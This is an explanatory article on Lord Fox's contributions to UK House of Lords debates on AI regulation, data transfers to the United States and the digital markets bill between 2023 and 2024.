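# Lord Fox on the UK Government's Approach to AI Regulation, 2023 to 2026

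## The 2023 white paper and Lord Fox's role in the Lords

Christopher Fox, Lord Fox, is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and a former industrial executive. He has been his party's business spokesperson in the Lords since 20 February 2023. Five weeks after he took the role, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced that it planned to regulate artificial intelligence through existing regulators, without a new law for the time being. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised a frontier AI bill to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models, but did not introduce it. Lord Fox said little about AI regulation in these years, and some of it came in short questions to ministers. How much can be concluded from his remarks depends on the policy he was asking about and the rules governing his questions.

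### The AI white paper

The UK's Conservative government published its AI white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March 2023. White papers set out government policy and often lead to a bill, but in this one ministers expressly put the bill off. Nadine Dorries, then the minister for digital affairs, had previewed the plan the previous summer in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), which accompanied an earlier policy paper. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded to that policy paper.

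The plan centred on a sector-regulator model, in which existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields under shared principles, with no new AI regulator. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, told peers in October 2023 that the label is slightly misleading, because bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, already cover every sector. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Ostmann said the real contrast was between existing regulators and something new.

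Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In their example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. For the same reason, they avoided a fixed legal definition of AI and described it by two traits. AI systems are adaptive because they learn patterns from data that people often cannot easily discern, which makes their results hard to explain. They are also autonomous because some make decisions without continuing human control, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the results.

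Five principles were to guide the regulators:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep looking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI and how it reaches decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
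- **Accountability and governance.** Someone identifiable should answer for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able, where appropriate, to challenge a harmful decision.

None of this had legal force of its own. On the last principle, ministers said their approach would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage". They also accepted that the principles could conflict. For instance, checking an algorithm for fairness may require sensitive personal data about the people it is used to assess, and the relevant regulator would have to decide which consideration to prioritise.

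The UK government opposed creating a cross-sector AI regulator, arguing that existing bodies knew their own fields best and that a new one would cause confusion and probably conflict with their work. It also opposed immediate legislation, partly because onerous new requirements could hold back innovation and partly because the technology was moving quickly and ministers wanted more evidence before they fixed anything in statute. They cited a review in which Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned against rushing.

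Businesses had told the government that the patchwork of regulators was the problem, with overlapping demands in some places and gaps in others. Ministers agreed but kept the patchwork, so the scheme depended heavily on a set of "central functions" inside government to coordinate it. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and scan for new ones. They would also support innovators, educate businesses and the public, and keep the British approach compatible with rules abroad. Where a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the central risk team was to propose a remedy, such as changing a regulator's remit.

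Witnesses before the Communications and Digital Committee broadly liked the idea of regulating AI close to the point of use but doubted that the conditions for it existed. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association that supported the white paper, said there were more than 95 regulators, with very uneven expertise in AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, thought funding should be compared with that of aviation or medicines regulators, at tens of millions of pounds a year. Holden's members also wanted the central function to be independent of ministers, which the government had left open for the longer term. Ministers had promised a detailed roadmap within six months, but it was late, and the witnesses were still expecting it in mid-October.

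### The duty to have regard

The white paper did contain one proposal for statutory regulation, meaning rules or duties set in or under an Act of Parliament. The government expected to place a duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". Some regulators had complained that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles, and the duty would have given them one.

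The proposed duty was light. A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could then conclude that its sector needed no action on one or more of them. The duty would have applied to regulators, not companies, and ministers would drop the idea if monitoring suggested that the voluntary arrangement was working. Birtwistle called the duty "very minimalistic" and reported that some regulators privately doubted it would change their decisions. He suggested strengthening it, for example by making regulators report to Parliament on what they had done.

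In a briefing for a debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023, the House of Lords Library (2023) set out both the government's initial refusal to legislate and the duty on regulators expected later. So a peer who asked about legislation after that date could have meant this duty, direct obligations on companies, or a new regulator with its own statute.

### A job applicant's case

The government used a fictional recruitment firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, to show how its framework would operate. A real recruitment agency might buy software to read application forms and draw up shortlists. If the developer trained the software on past placements, few of which put women into engineering jobs, it could rank women lower.

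Existing law covers much of this. The Equality Act 2010, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) oversees, forbids this kind of discrimination. The application forms contain personal data, so data protection law, which the ICO oversees, requires the agency to process them fairly and restricts decisions made by software alone. Because the firm is an agency, the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also has an interest. Under the white paper, the government would encourage the three bodies to write joint guidance, which might cover what to tell applicants, how to vet a supplier, how to test for bias and how a rejected candidate could object.

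If an ordinary employer runs the same software in its own personnel department, the agency inspectorate has no role. The EHRC and the ICO each still cover part of the problem, but Birtwistle gave the committee hiring as an example of a gap, because Britain had no recruitment or employment regulator to apply the principles. The gap matters most where the software is bad without being clearly unlawful. A tool that marks people down for the layout of their CV, for example, may be arbitrary without discriminating against any protected group. Ministers wrote that high-impact AI decisions should not be arbitrary, but it is much less clear which regulator would enforce that against an employer.

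The rejected applicant would still have any claims available under existing equality and data protection law. Joint guidance would mainly help the firm by making its obligations easier to follow.

There is also a regulatory gap higher up the supply chain. Suppose the shortlisting tool runs on another company's large language model, a general-purpose text system of the kind behind ChatGPT. The UK government conceded that such models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Birtwistle gave a medical example. The medicines regulator can require a model to be non-discriminatory when it goes into a medical device, but cannot impose the same fix on everyone else who uses that model. In March 2023 ministers thought it premature to take specific action on these models. They did suggest one statutory measure, a reporting requirement for models above a certain size, measured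 by the computing power used to train them.

### Lord Fox's brief and Lord Clement-Jones's

Lord Fox worked mainly in industry before he became a peer in 2014. He took a chemistry degree at Imperial College London, then worked as an engineer in the petroleum industry and spent a year in the nuclear industry, according to Debating Matters' *Lord Fox, Chris Fox*. He went on to hold senior posts at the food company Tate & Lyle and the engineering groups Smiths and GKN, and was chief executive of the Liberal Democrats from 2009 to 2011. In September 2014, in *My primary aim will be to promote engineering in the UK*, Fox (2014) described applying technology "to make things" as the thread of his career and said that advanced manufacturing needed people with the right skills. He sat on the Lords Science and Technology Committee from June 2015 to July 2019, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Fox*,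 and then on the committees for economic affairs and international agreements. His front-bench post from June 2017 was Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, and since 20 February 2023 the UK Parliament record has listed him as spokesperson for Business.

Lord Fox is easy to confuse with Baroness Fox of Buckley (Claire Fox), and a search of the Lords record for "Fox" can bring up both. Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Fox of Buckley* shows that she joined the House in September 2020 and has no party affiliation there. Her speeches do not represent his views.

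The Liberal Democrat peer responsible for AI policy was not Lord Fox but Tim Clement-Jones, Lord Clement-Jones. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists him as Liberal Democrat Lords Spokesperson (Science, Innovation and Technology) since 20 February 2023, the day Lord Fox's present post began. Lord Clement-Jones had been spokesperson for Digital from 9 June 2017, and he chaired the Lords select committee on artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018. In *King's Speech (4th Day) Debate*, Clement-Jones (2024) called himself "the DSIT spokesperson on these Benches", referring to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wrote the white paper. The party's *Liberal Democrat Peers* divides the two jobs the same way under slightly different titles, with Science and Innovation for Lord Clement-Jones and Business and Trade for Lord Fox.

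Lord Fox has accordingly taken part in fewer debates involving that department than Lord Clement-Jones. The website Parallel Parliament, which sorts debates by member and department, lists 11 for Lord Fox in *11 Lord Fox debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, including one on medical research charities, and 42 for Lord Clement-Jones. The counts may date from different days, so the comparison is rough. Lord Clement-Jones argued for statutory regulation of AI as the party's technology spokesperson. Lord Fox made no such statement, so that view should not be attributed to him.

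### What a supplementary question can show

Oral questions open business in the Lords from Monday to Thursday. The House takes up to four, allowing ten minutes for each, including answers. UK Parliament's *Statements, questions and motions*, a chapter of the House's handbook, the Companion, describes the procedure. Clerks normally draw the questions by ballot four weeks ahead. The member who tabled a question stands and asks permission to put it, without reading it out, and the minister replies in about 75 words. Any peer may then ask the minister short follow-ups, called supplementary questions.

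A supplementary question should contain no more than two points and keep to the subject of the original question. It is meant to draw out information, and the handbook tells members not to include statements of opinion. The House's standing orders, the formal rules underlying the handbook, also forbid any debate on oral questions (UK Parliament, *Order ID:358*, 2025).

In May 2026 the government's chief whip, who manages its business in the House, had to remind peers to ask questions and not make speeches (Westminster Brief, *Arrangement of Business*, 2026). The whip also said that after a Labour member has asked the opening question, another Labour member should expect to wait until the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the independent crossbenchers and perhaps the bishops have had a turn. A smaller party may well get only one turn in ten minutes.

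Lord Fox's contribution on AI regulation in October 2023 was a question about skills. Such a question shows what a peer chose to raise in the time available, but it does not settle which remedy the peer prefers. For example, a peer who asks how many AI specialists a regulator employs might want more money for that regulator, a new regulator, or just the number. What the peer leaves out shows even less, because a question that makes two points on one subject has no room for the peer's position on everything else.

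## Lord Fox's question of October 2023 and the decision not to legislate

On 24 October 2023, a week before the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Conservative peer Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate asked ministers how they planned to monitor and control AI. Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in the science department, answered for the government. After seven supplementary questions, several peers tried to speak at once, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023). Baroness Williams of Trafford, a Conservative, said it was the Liberal Democrats' turn, and Lord Fox asked the next question.

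Most of the earlier questions were about risk. Peers had asked about deepfakes of politicians, an overseas company's contract to collect NHS data, AI in government departments and voluntary guidelines for big technology companies. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, had asked for more public engagement, and Lord Fox said he was following on from him. He said that AI could bring huge commercial benefits, and that the House had talked about the dangers, "but there are benefits as well". He cited the Made Smarter Review as evidence that "the management skills to implement the digital opportunities of today are insufficient", and said they would therefore be insufficient for future opportunities too. He asked what Camrose and his colleagues in the business department were doing to make sure the country had the skills to take advantage of AI.

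In his question, Lord Fox expressed only the view that AI has large commercial benefits and that British management is not ready for them. He did not say whether Parliament should legislate.

### The Made Smarter Review

The UK government commissioned the *Made Smarter Review 2017* from industry, and Juergen Maier, then chief executive of Siemens UK, led it. His team consulted more than 200 organisations over ten months. They studied manufacturing, and considered AI alongside robotics, 3D printing and networked sensors. They estimated that these technologies could be worth up to £455 billion to UK manufacturing over a decade and create a net 175,000 jobs across the economy. But British firms were slow to adopt them. The UK had 33 robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 93 in the United States and 170 in Germany.

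Maier's team called a lack of skills, mostly technical ones, the greatest barrier, although cybersecurity came top in their own survey of manufacturers. Their main skills proposal was to retrain a million industrial workers over five years, using an online training platform and allowances that industry and government would fund together. They reported that firms lacked people who could develop and deploy AI, but thought the larger problem might be whether existing staff could work alongside it.

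The team blamed slow adoption, especially among small and medium-sized firms, largely on a lack of information and "poor management practices". They also cited a 2016 survey of manufacturers in which 44% gave lack of understanding as their main reason for not investing in automation and related technology. These failings lie with the people who decide what a company buys, so training shop-floor workers would not fix them.

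So Lord Fox's citation was fair, though the point he picked out was narrower than the one the review is best known for. The review was also six years old and about factories, and he himself extended its point to AI across the economy in 2023. That was reasonable, since a firm whose managers could not work out what to do with sensors and robots may well struggle with AI. But the review could not show that the weakness had lasted or that it extended to other kinds of business, such as law firms.

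### The minister's reply

Camrose called the point "a really important one". He said that no defined curriculum of AI skills existed anywhere, because AI involved so many different skills, including data science, analytics and computer science. He said the government was putting "very serious funds" into education, from school through college to advanced study. He agreed that acceptance and adoption of AI were key to realising its value.

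Camrose did not mention managers or the business department. Lord Fox had asked about the people who decide whether a company uses AI and how it reorganises its work around it, but Camrose's answer was about what to teach future specialists. Maier's team had already explained that spending on schools and colleges could not close a skills gap quickly, because about 65% of the people who would make up the workforce of 2030 had left education by 2017. The exchange with Camrose was the last on Lord Kirkhope's question, so Lord Fox had no chance to press the point.

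### The case against early legislation

Camrose's main argument that autumn against legislating was that nobody yet understood the risks or the potential of AI well enough to regulate it without doing so prematurely. He had made this argument earlier on 24 October, after Lord Clement-Jones quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies and asked for "clear, effective and proportionate regulation". Premature rules, Camrose replied, would create needless friction for businesses or fail to protect people from dangers that no one had yet noticed.

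Camrose took the same line on 14 November, after the summit, when Labour's Lord Bassam of Brighton asked whether Britain would follow an American executive order on AI with its own provisions. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the minister was embarrassed that the government seemed to give regulating London's pedicabs a higher priority than regulating AI. Camrose was "not embarrassed in the slightest", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023). He quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had compared regulating AI at that stage to regulating commercial air travel in 1925. The evidence would come partly from a report on the state of the science that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was preparing after the summit.

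This argument is stronger for the most advanced models than for AI in general. Nobody in 2023 could say with confidence what the next generation of models would do, but the ways a shortlisting tool can harm job applicants were well known, and the white paper had described them. Camrose was also not entirely consistent. When Labour's Baroness Jones of Whitchurch asked in October why the government wanted only voluntary guidelines from technology companies, he said that the voluntary agreement was an American one and that it "needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary". He left the details to the summit.

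Camrose's second argument was that AI was already regulated. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, had told him on 14 November that a lack of rules might impede innovation. Lord Browne said that the United States and the European Union were giving companies certainty, that British firms would comply with those rules in order to sell there, and that the UK would end up with "external regulation and none of our own". Camrose objected to the suggestion that AI in Britain was unregulated. He said that data protection, human rights, competition and equality law all applied to it, and that the government wanted its approach to work smoothly with other countries' rules. This answered the charge that AI companies were operating outside the law, but not Lord Browne's main worry that other governments would be writing the rules British companies followed.

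Lord Browne returned to the subject on 4 December, asking when the government thought further legislation would be appropriate. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records the exchange, in which he said the policy "may generously be described as masterly inactivity". Camrose answered that every regulator had the power to act on AI within its remit and was doing so. He gave the example of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had just published an initial review of foundation models. The white paper had conceded that no single regulator was likely to cover these general-purpose systems. Lord Browne also asked about the legal basis for using AI in sensitive parts of the public sector, and Camrose promised to write to him.

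Camrose said in November that the government was "by no means anti legislation" and would consider acting when there was evidence of substantial risks that non-statutory measures could not deal with. He did not say how much evidence would be enough, who would judge it or by when, so peers could not tell whether the condition was close to being met.

### The February 2024 response

The government set out its next steps on 6 February 2024, when Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, published its response to the white paper consultation. Her written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2024) opened with AI's economic promise and a forecast that the UK market would be worth more than $1 trillion by 2035.

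The response kept the sector-regulator model and added some funding. In March, Camrose told peers that the package came to more than £100 million for regulators' skills and for AI research and innovation, including £10 million to prepare regulators for AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024)). This was a modest sum compared with the budgets of the aviation and medicines regulators, which Michael Birtwistle had used as a benchmark. Ministers also issued guidance on the five principles and asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. A new steering committee would help coordinate the regulators. Ministers still planned to introduce the duty to have regard to the principles at a later date.

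The government's position on legislation did change. In November Camrose had said only that the government had not ruled it out. In the response, the government accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" once the risks were better understood. One of Lord Holmes's fellow Conservatives read that passage to the House in March, according to Hansard, and also quoted the response's warning that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. Ministers were now consulting experts on possible binding measures for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and promised an update later in the year. At least for those developers, ministers were now considering when to legislate rather than whether to, but they still gave no date.

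The £10 million was also the closest Camrose's account came to an answer on skills, but it was for regulators' staff, and Lord Fox had asked about company managers.

### Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Clement-Jones had been attacking the white paper since the summer. On 26 June 2023 he asked how Camrose could reconcile its "tentative and voluntary sectoral approach" with the prime minister's statement that unregulated AI threatened humanity's existence, and whether "a screeching U-turn" was coming. Camrose rejected the word "tentative". He said the aim was to avoid duplicating the work of existing regulators, avoid chasing particular fast-changing technologies, and stay adaptable (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

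Lord Clement-Jones made the fuller case in the debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023. He thought the white paper was largely right about the risks but proposed far too weak a remedy. He said it would amount to "toothless exhortation" by existing regulators and would do nothing in areas without a regulator. He accepted that equality and data protection law covered some of the issues, but said that no law required developers to design their systems to be transparent, explainable and accountable, and that it was very unclear who was liable when a system performed badly. In the speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, he asked for regulation across all sectors, scaled to risk, with specific rules in fields such as financial services and common standards for testing, impact assessment, audit and monitoring.

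He also disputed that regulation would hold business back. He argued that companies needed clear central oversight, "not a patchwork of regulation", and that the public would be slow to accept AI it did not trust. He added that British developers with international ambitions would have to meet European and American standards whatever the UK did. Lord Browne made a similar argument in November. Camrose's reply about existing law does not answer the argument, because existing law was the patchwork Fox was criticising.

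In March 2024 the House of Lords debated a concrete alternative, Lord Holmes's private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It had its second reading, the stage at which peers discuss a bill's general principles, on 22 March, and Holmes explained it clause by clause. The bill would create an AI authority, though not a large one, to check whether existing regulators could cope with AI and identify the gaps between them. He gave the example of a person rejected by an AI shortlisting system who had no obvious place to seek redress. The bill would also put principles into law, many of them from the white paper. "If they are good enough to be in the White Paper," he said, ministers should commit to them.

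Under other clauses, an organisation would have an AI responsible officer to see that it used AI safely and without bias. In a small firm, someone could fill this role alongside other work. Anyone supplying a product or service that involved AI would have to label it, and developers would have to report to the authority any third-party data or intellectual property they had used. The bill also provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products on real customers under supervision, and for public consultation, which Lord Holmes thought was perhaps the most important clause. Ministers could later create offences and fines through regulations. In response to the argument that the government did not yet know enough to legislate, Lord Holmes asked what it would know in twelve months about consumer protection or labelling that it did not know already.

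Lord Clement-Jones backed the bill on his party's behalf, saying "We on these Benches wish the Bill very well" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*). He saw it as a major step forward but also wanted cross-sector rules for companies that develop or adopt AI, and a route to redress for the public. He pointed out that the workplace had no effective regulator, that the public sector still had no public register of automated decisions, and that the government saw no need for explicit legislation on live facial recognition. He also wanted personality rights to protect writers, artists and performers, and international agreement on common standards.

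Camrose had reservations about nearly every clause. He said a coordinating team inside his department could do the authority's job for now, without a statute. He thought it too soon to require AI officers even at developers of the most capable systems, and said the requirement could burden other companies out of proportion to the risk. He added that no labelling technology had yet proved workable at scale. The bill nevertheless passed its third reading, the last stage in the Lords, on 10 May and went to the Commons. At that reading, Labour's Lord Leong said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation".

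Lord Clement-Jones wanted to know what the law should require of the people who build and use AI, while Lord Fox wanted to know whether British companies had managers capable of using it profitably. Lord Clement-Jones cared about both. In the July debate he called for "a massive skills and upskilling agenda" in the same speech as his case for regulation. Lord Fox's interest in skills therefore does not show whether he agreed with his colleague about regulation. Lord Clement-Jones had already put the party's question about regulation by the time Lord Fox spoke on 24 October, and support for Lord Holmes's bill from "these Benches" is a statement of the party's position, not of each member's reasons.

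### Lord Fox in the business debates

The October exchange is the only one on AI regulation among the science department debates that Parallel Parliament lists for Lord Fox. He spoke more often in debates with the Department for Business and Trade. Between September 2023 and January 2024 he spoke there about compensation for victims of the Post Office scandal, the future of steelmaking at Port Talbot and strike rules, but said little about AI. On 13 September he read out the reported membership of a new business council advising the prime minister, which included the AI company Google DeepMind. He complained that small firms would struggle to be heard alongside such members, according to the transcripts in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Investment Summit* (2023).

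Lord Fox touched on the subject again on 22 January 2024, during a question about regulatory approval for new products. The minister, Lord Johnson of Lainston, had called Britain one of the most innovative regulatory environments in the world for AI and new technology. Lord Fox instead said that people in the technology industry had told him France was luring away start-ups that should have begun in the UK, and he asked Lord Johnson to find out how. Lord Johnson answered that Britain was one of only three trillion-dollar technology economies, to which Lord Fox replied, "Complacent" (Parallel Parliament, *UK-EU Trade*, 2024).

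His one direct comment on AI in these debates was about competition. On 5 December 2023, the day after Lord Browne complained of masterly inactivity, Lord Fox told peers at the second reading of a bill on digital markets that "Big tech is busy wrapping its tentacles around AI" (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*, 2023). He meant the investments and partnerships through which the largest companies were drawing in AI start-ups, and he wanted the CMA to use the bill's new powers to keep the technology open. Those powers covered market dominance, and he did not extend the argument to the safety or fairness of AI systems.

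## Lord Fox on data transfers and digital markets, 2023 to 2024

Lord Fox questioned Viscount Camrose at much greater length in two other debates that winter, one on sending personal data to the United States and one on the power of the largest technology companies. Neither was about the AI white paper, so they show how he judged regulation in those two fields, not what he thought of AI law. Both were debates on legislation, which gave him time to make an argument, and in the second he could interrupt the minister when an answer did not satisfy him.

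### The UK-US data bridge

British law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, but ministers can lift the restriction for a country whose protections they judge adequate. The UK Government's *The Data Protection (Adequacy) (United States of America) Regulations 2023* (2023) lifted it for certain transfers to America. Since 12 October 2023, British businesses have been able to send personal data to American organisations that have joined a scheme known as the data bridge, without the special contract terms otherwise required. To join, an American organisation certifies each year that it follows a set of privacy principles, and its name goes on a public list. Banks, insurers and telecoms companies cannot take part. The scheme extends a larger agreement between the United States and the European Union.

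Lord Clement-Jones brought the regulations to the House on 22 November 2023 with a regret motion, which lets peers criticise regulations without stopping them. Most of his complaints were about process. The science department had laid the regulations without a finished impact assessment or a public consultation, and it had replaced its explanatory memorandum only days before the debate. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *53rd Report of Session 2022–23* (2023) had already drawn the regulations to the House's special attention. Lord Clement-Jones also cited the Information Commissioner's warning that the scheme had no close equivalent of some British rights, including the right to have a person review an automated decision, such as a job rejection. Lord Fox did not take up that point.

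Lord Fox said he would not discuss the process. He supported the aim of a data bridge but feared that the department was underselling it. He asked how the scheme would work, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection (Adequacy) (United States of America) Regulations 2023* (2023).

Lord Fox began with the department's statement that its officials had worked closely with American "counterparts". The department had also told the scrutiny committee that the United States had no comprehensive data protection framework and that its rules tend to vary by sector and state. He asked who these counterparts were and how officials knew that California and Florida would treat the data alike. Camrose replied that the scheme was federal and needed no approval from individual states. The main counterpart was the US Department of Commerce, which runs the scheme.

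Lord Fox then turned to certification, saying that "self-certifying is another word for ticking boxes". He asked who would check that companies had certified themselves properly, whether there would be an annual report, and how a member of the public could know that an organisation receiving their data was validly certified. Camrose said the US Department of Commerce had promised to carry out verification checks and hold periodic discussions with the British government. The science secretary also had a legal duty to monitor developments and to amend or revoke the regulations if necessary. The answer was substantive, but Camrose did not offer an annual report or say how many companies the department would check or how often, so peers could not tell how effective the checks would be.

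Lord Fox asked what would happen if the Information Commissioner found that an American organisation had broken the rules. Camrose named the Federal Trade Commission and the US Department of Transportation as enforcement bodies, and said that the Commissioner's office had published a tool to help people use the complaints system. He did not explain how a case would get from the British regulator to the American ones.

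Lord Fox also asked who would be liable for a breach, and whether the legal separation between companies would shield the British firm that had sent the data. Camrose never answered this. He came closest in a reply to Labour's Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, when he said that a British organisation must still obey UK data protection law when it decides to share data. That covers the decision to send the data, but it does not settle who compensates the person concerned if the American recipient later misuses it.

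Lord Fox expected a third case from Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner whose cases had led the EU's highest court to strike down two earlier data agreements with the United States. In his last main question, he asked whether Britain would automatically cancel its own bridge if the court struck down the new agreement, and what would happen to companies that had already moved their data. Camrose said that the British decision was separate and that a ruling against the EU agreement would not directly affect it, but Lord Clement-Jones said he could see no legal reason why the British bridge should survive.

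Camrose was right on the narrow legal point, because a European court cannot revoke regulations made under a British statute. But the bridge is an extension of the European scheme, and would be unlikely to work for long if the Americans stopped running that scheme or had to rebuild it. Camrose said only that the government would keep working with the United States, and did not say what companies should do about data they had already sent.

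Lord Fox also asked how the bridge would affect British firms whose business was storing data in the UK, and whether political parties could now move their voter databases to American servers. Camrose did not mention the storage firms but said his department would follow up on voter data. Lord Clement-Jones then withdrew his motion.

### An exemption for large technology companies

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill gave the CMA power to designate firms that dominate a digital activity as having "strategic market status". The CMA can set rules of conduct for each designated firm, such as a ban on discriminating between the businesses that use its platform, and can fine a firm that breaks them. Camrose helped take the bill through the Lords in the same months that he was telling peers it was too early to legislate on AI. When two peers asked him at second reading how the bill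 would cope with AI, he said ministers had designed it to be neutral between technologies and flexible enough to adapt.

Lord Fox broadly welcomed the bill. His main objection was to clause 29, the "countervailing benefits exemption", which peers debated in committee on 24 January 2024. The clause required the CMA to close an investigation into whether a firm had broken one of the CMA's rules if the firm proved that its conduct benefited users, that the benefits outweighed the harm to competition and could not be had without the conduct, and that the conduct was proportionate and did not prevent effective competition. Camrose gave the example of a platform that bans an app and says it did so to protect users' security. The CMA would drop the case only if the firm produced good evidence, such as a report from independent security experts.

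Lord Fox opened for the Liberal Democrats, mostly using material from Lord Clement-Jones, who had handed him the group of amendments because he expected to be away, but then attended. According to Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), Lord Fox apologised for giving "a slightly long speech on his behalf". The speech is good evidence of the party's position, since he said "in our opinion" and "we believe", but his later interruptions of the minister are better evidence of what he would have chosen to say himself.

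In the speech he called the exemption "a significant loophole, not a small one". He expected the largest companies to claim one doubtful benefit after another. Even if the CMA rejected every claim, it would have to spend time and money measuring them, and the companies had far more of both. He also thought the exemption unnecessary, because another clause already obliged the CMA to consider whatever a firm said in its defence. He wanted peers to remove it. If they kept it, one of Lord Clement-Jones's amendments would have let the CMA decide whether to accept a claimed benefit, and another would have made firms supply their evidence earlier. A further amendment would have let the CMA ask the High Court for an injunction, which he said usually took about three days, while the ordinary process took months or years.

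Camrose replied that the exemption could not delay a case, because the CMA would consider it during the investigation, which had a six-month deadline either way. In urgent cases the CMA could make a temporary order. This answered part of the complaint about delay, but did not address the burden on the CMA of working through weak claims within those six months.

### The dispute over "indispensable"

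The original bill had required the firm's conduct to be "indispensable" to the benefits. Late in its passage through the Commons, the government replaced this with a requirement that the benefits "could not be realised without the conduct". Baroness Jones wanted to restore "indispensable", and Lord Fox supported her. He argued that the word was likely to mean a high standard in competition law, so removing it had lowered the standard.

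Camrose said the new words were clearer and set the same standard, "neither higher nor lower". A firm would still have to prove there was "no other reasonable, practicable way" to achieve the same benefits with less harm to competition. Lord Fox interrupted, saying "They are not the same—they are not synonymous," and told Camrose that he had "absolutely proved the point". Camrose answered that he found the two wordings indistinguishable.

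The difference could matter in a case like the banned app. Suppose the platform could have protected its users by inspecting every app individually, but at enormous cost. The ban was then arguably not indispensable, because an alternative existed, although the platform could say that the alternative was not practicable. Lord Fox's objection therefore had substance, but it was to the minister's explanation. The bill's wording, that the benefits "could not be realised without the conduct", looks about as strict as the old wording if a court reads it literally.

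Other peers objected on different grounds. Viscount Colville of Culross, an independent crossbencher, asked why the government had changed the wording if the meaning was the same. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, pointed out that the courts had already tested "indispensable" but not its replacement. Another Conservative, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, asked which stakeholders had found the old word unclear, and Camrose could not tell her.

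Camrose (2024) tried again in a letter to peers two days later. He wrote that both versions meant there must be no other reasonable, practicable way to get the benefits, so on his account "indispensable" had never been as strict as Lord Fox supposed. He added that past rulings would not have applied directly anyway, because the exemption belonged to an entirely new regime. Yet he also said that similar exemptions in older competition law should help the courts interpret this one. One of them, in the Competition Act 1998, uses the word "indispensable", as Lord Colville had mentioned in the debate. If ministers wanted the courts to draw on that exemption, the simplest way would have been to keep its wording. Camrose again did not name anyone who had been confused, writing only that stakeholders "on all sides" had wanted clarity.

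Baroness Jones withdrew her lead amendment in committee, which is usual at that stage, and brought the issue back in March. On 11 March peers defeated the government by 209 votes to 193. All 61 Liberal Democrats who voted opposed the government, as did four Conservatives, according to *Government Defeat in Lords* (2024). The News Media Association welcomed the result in *Peers Move To Strengthen New Regime For Digital Markets* (2024) on behalf of newspaper publishers, who hoped the new regime would get them better terms from the platforms.

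The Commons rejected the Lords' change, the Lords did not insist on it, and the bill became law on 24 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's record of its stages. Section 29 of the Act therefore has the government's wording, and the CMA must still close an investigation when a firm meets the test. The argument may still have done some good, because British courts can sometimes consult a minister's statements to Parliament when the wording of an Act is ambiguous, and Camrose had said repeatedly that the threshold was as high as before.

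### Mergers, collective claims and technical standards

Later on 24 January, Lord Fox supported two amendments to give the CMA more control over takeovers by the designated firms. At second reading he had said that Google bought 168 companies between 2008 and 2018, Facebook 71 and Amazon 60, and that competition authorities had waved the deals through. A start-up can look too small to matter when a giant buys it, even if it would have grown into a serious rival. The bill made designated firms report their mergers but, as he pointed out, gave the CMA no new power to stop them. The CMA would still have to prove that a deal was "more likely than not" to reduce competition substantially. He asked for "a tougher merger control regime" in the sectors where the CMA had designated a firm, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

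To show the scale of these companies, he said that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple together had revenues of nearly £400 billion in 2022. That figure was far too low, since Apple alone reported sales of about $394 billion that year. The correct total would have strengthened his argument.

He used the same number to argue that people harmed by these firms should be able to sue as a group. Hardly anyone could afford to take on such a company alone, he said, and to stop people banding together was "to deny them justice". Lord Clement-Jones had signed this amendment too, but Lord Fox backed its principle in his own words and said he would accept different drafting. Camrose's letter strengthens the argument somewhat, because the exemption in clause 29 would not bind a court hearing a private claim. Someone harmed by conduct the CMA had excused might still win damages, if they could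 pay for the case.

On a later committee day Lord Fox returned to the cost of going to court. A Supreme Court ruling had cast doubt on many agreements under which outside investors pay for group claims in return for a share of any award. The bill fixed this only for some cases in the specialist competition tribunal, and Lord Fox supported a wider fix. Lord Hodgson, who wanted a review of litigation funding, had raised concerns about how much of an award the investors keep. Lord Fox called these second-order problems, because "If there is no case, there is no 50:50 or 75:25."

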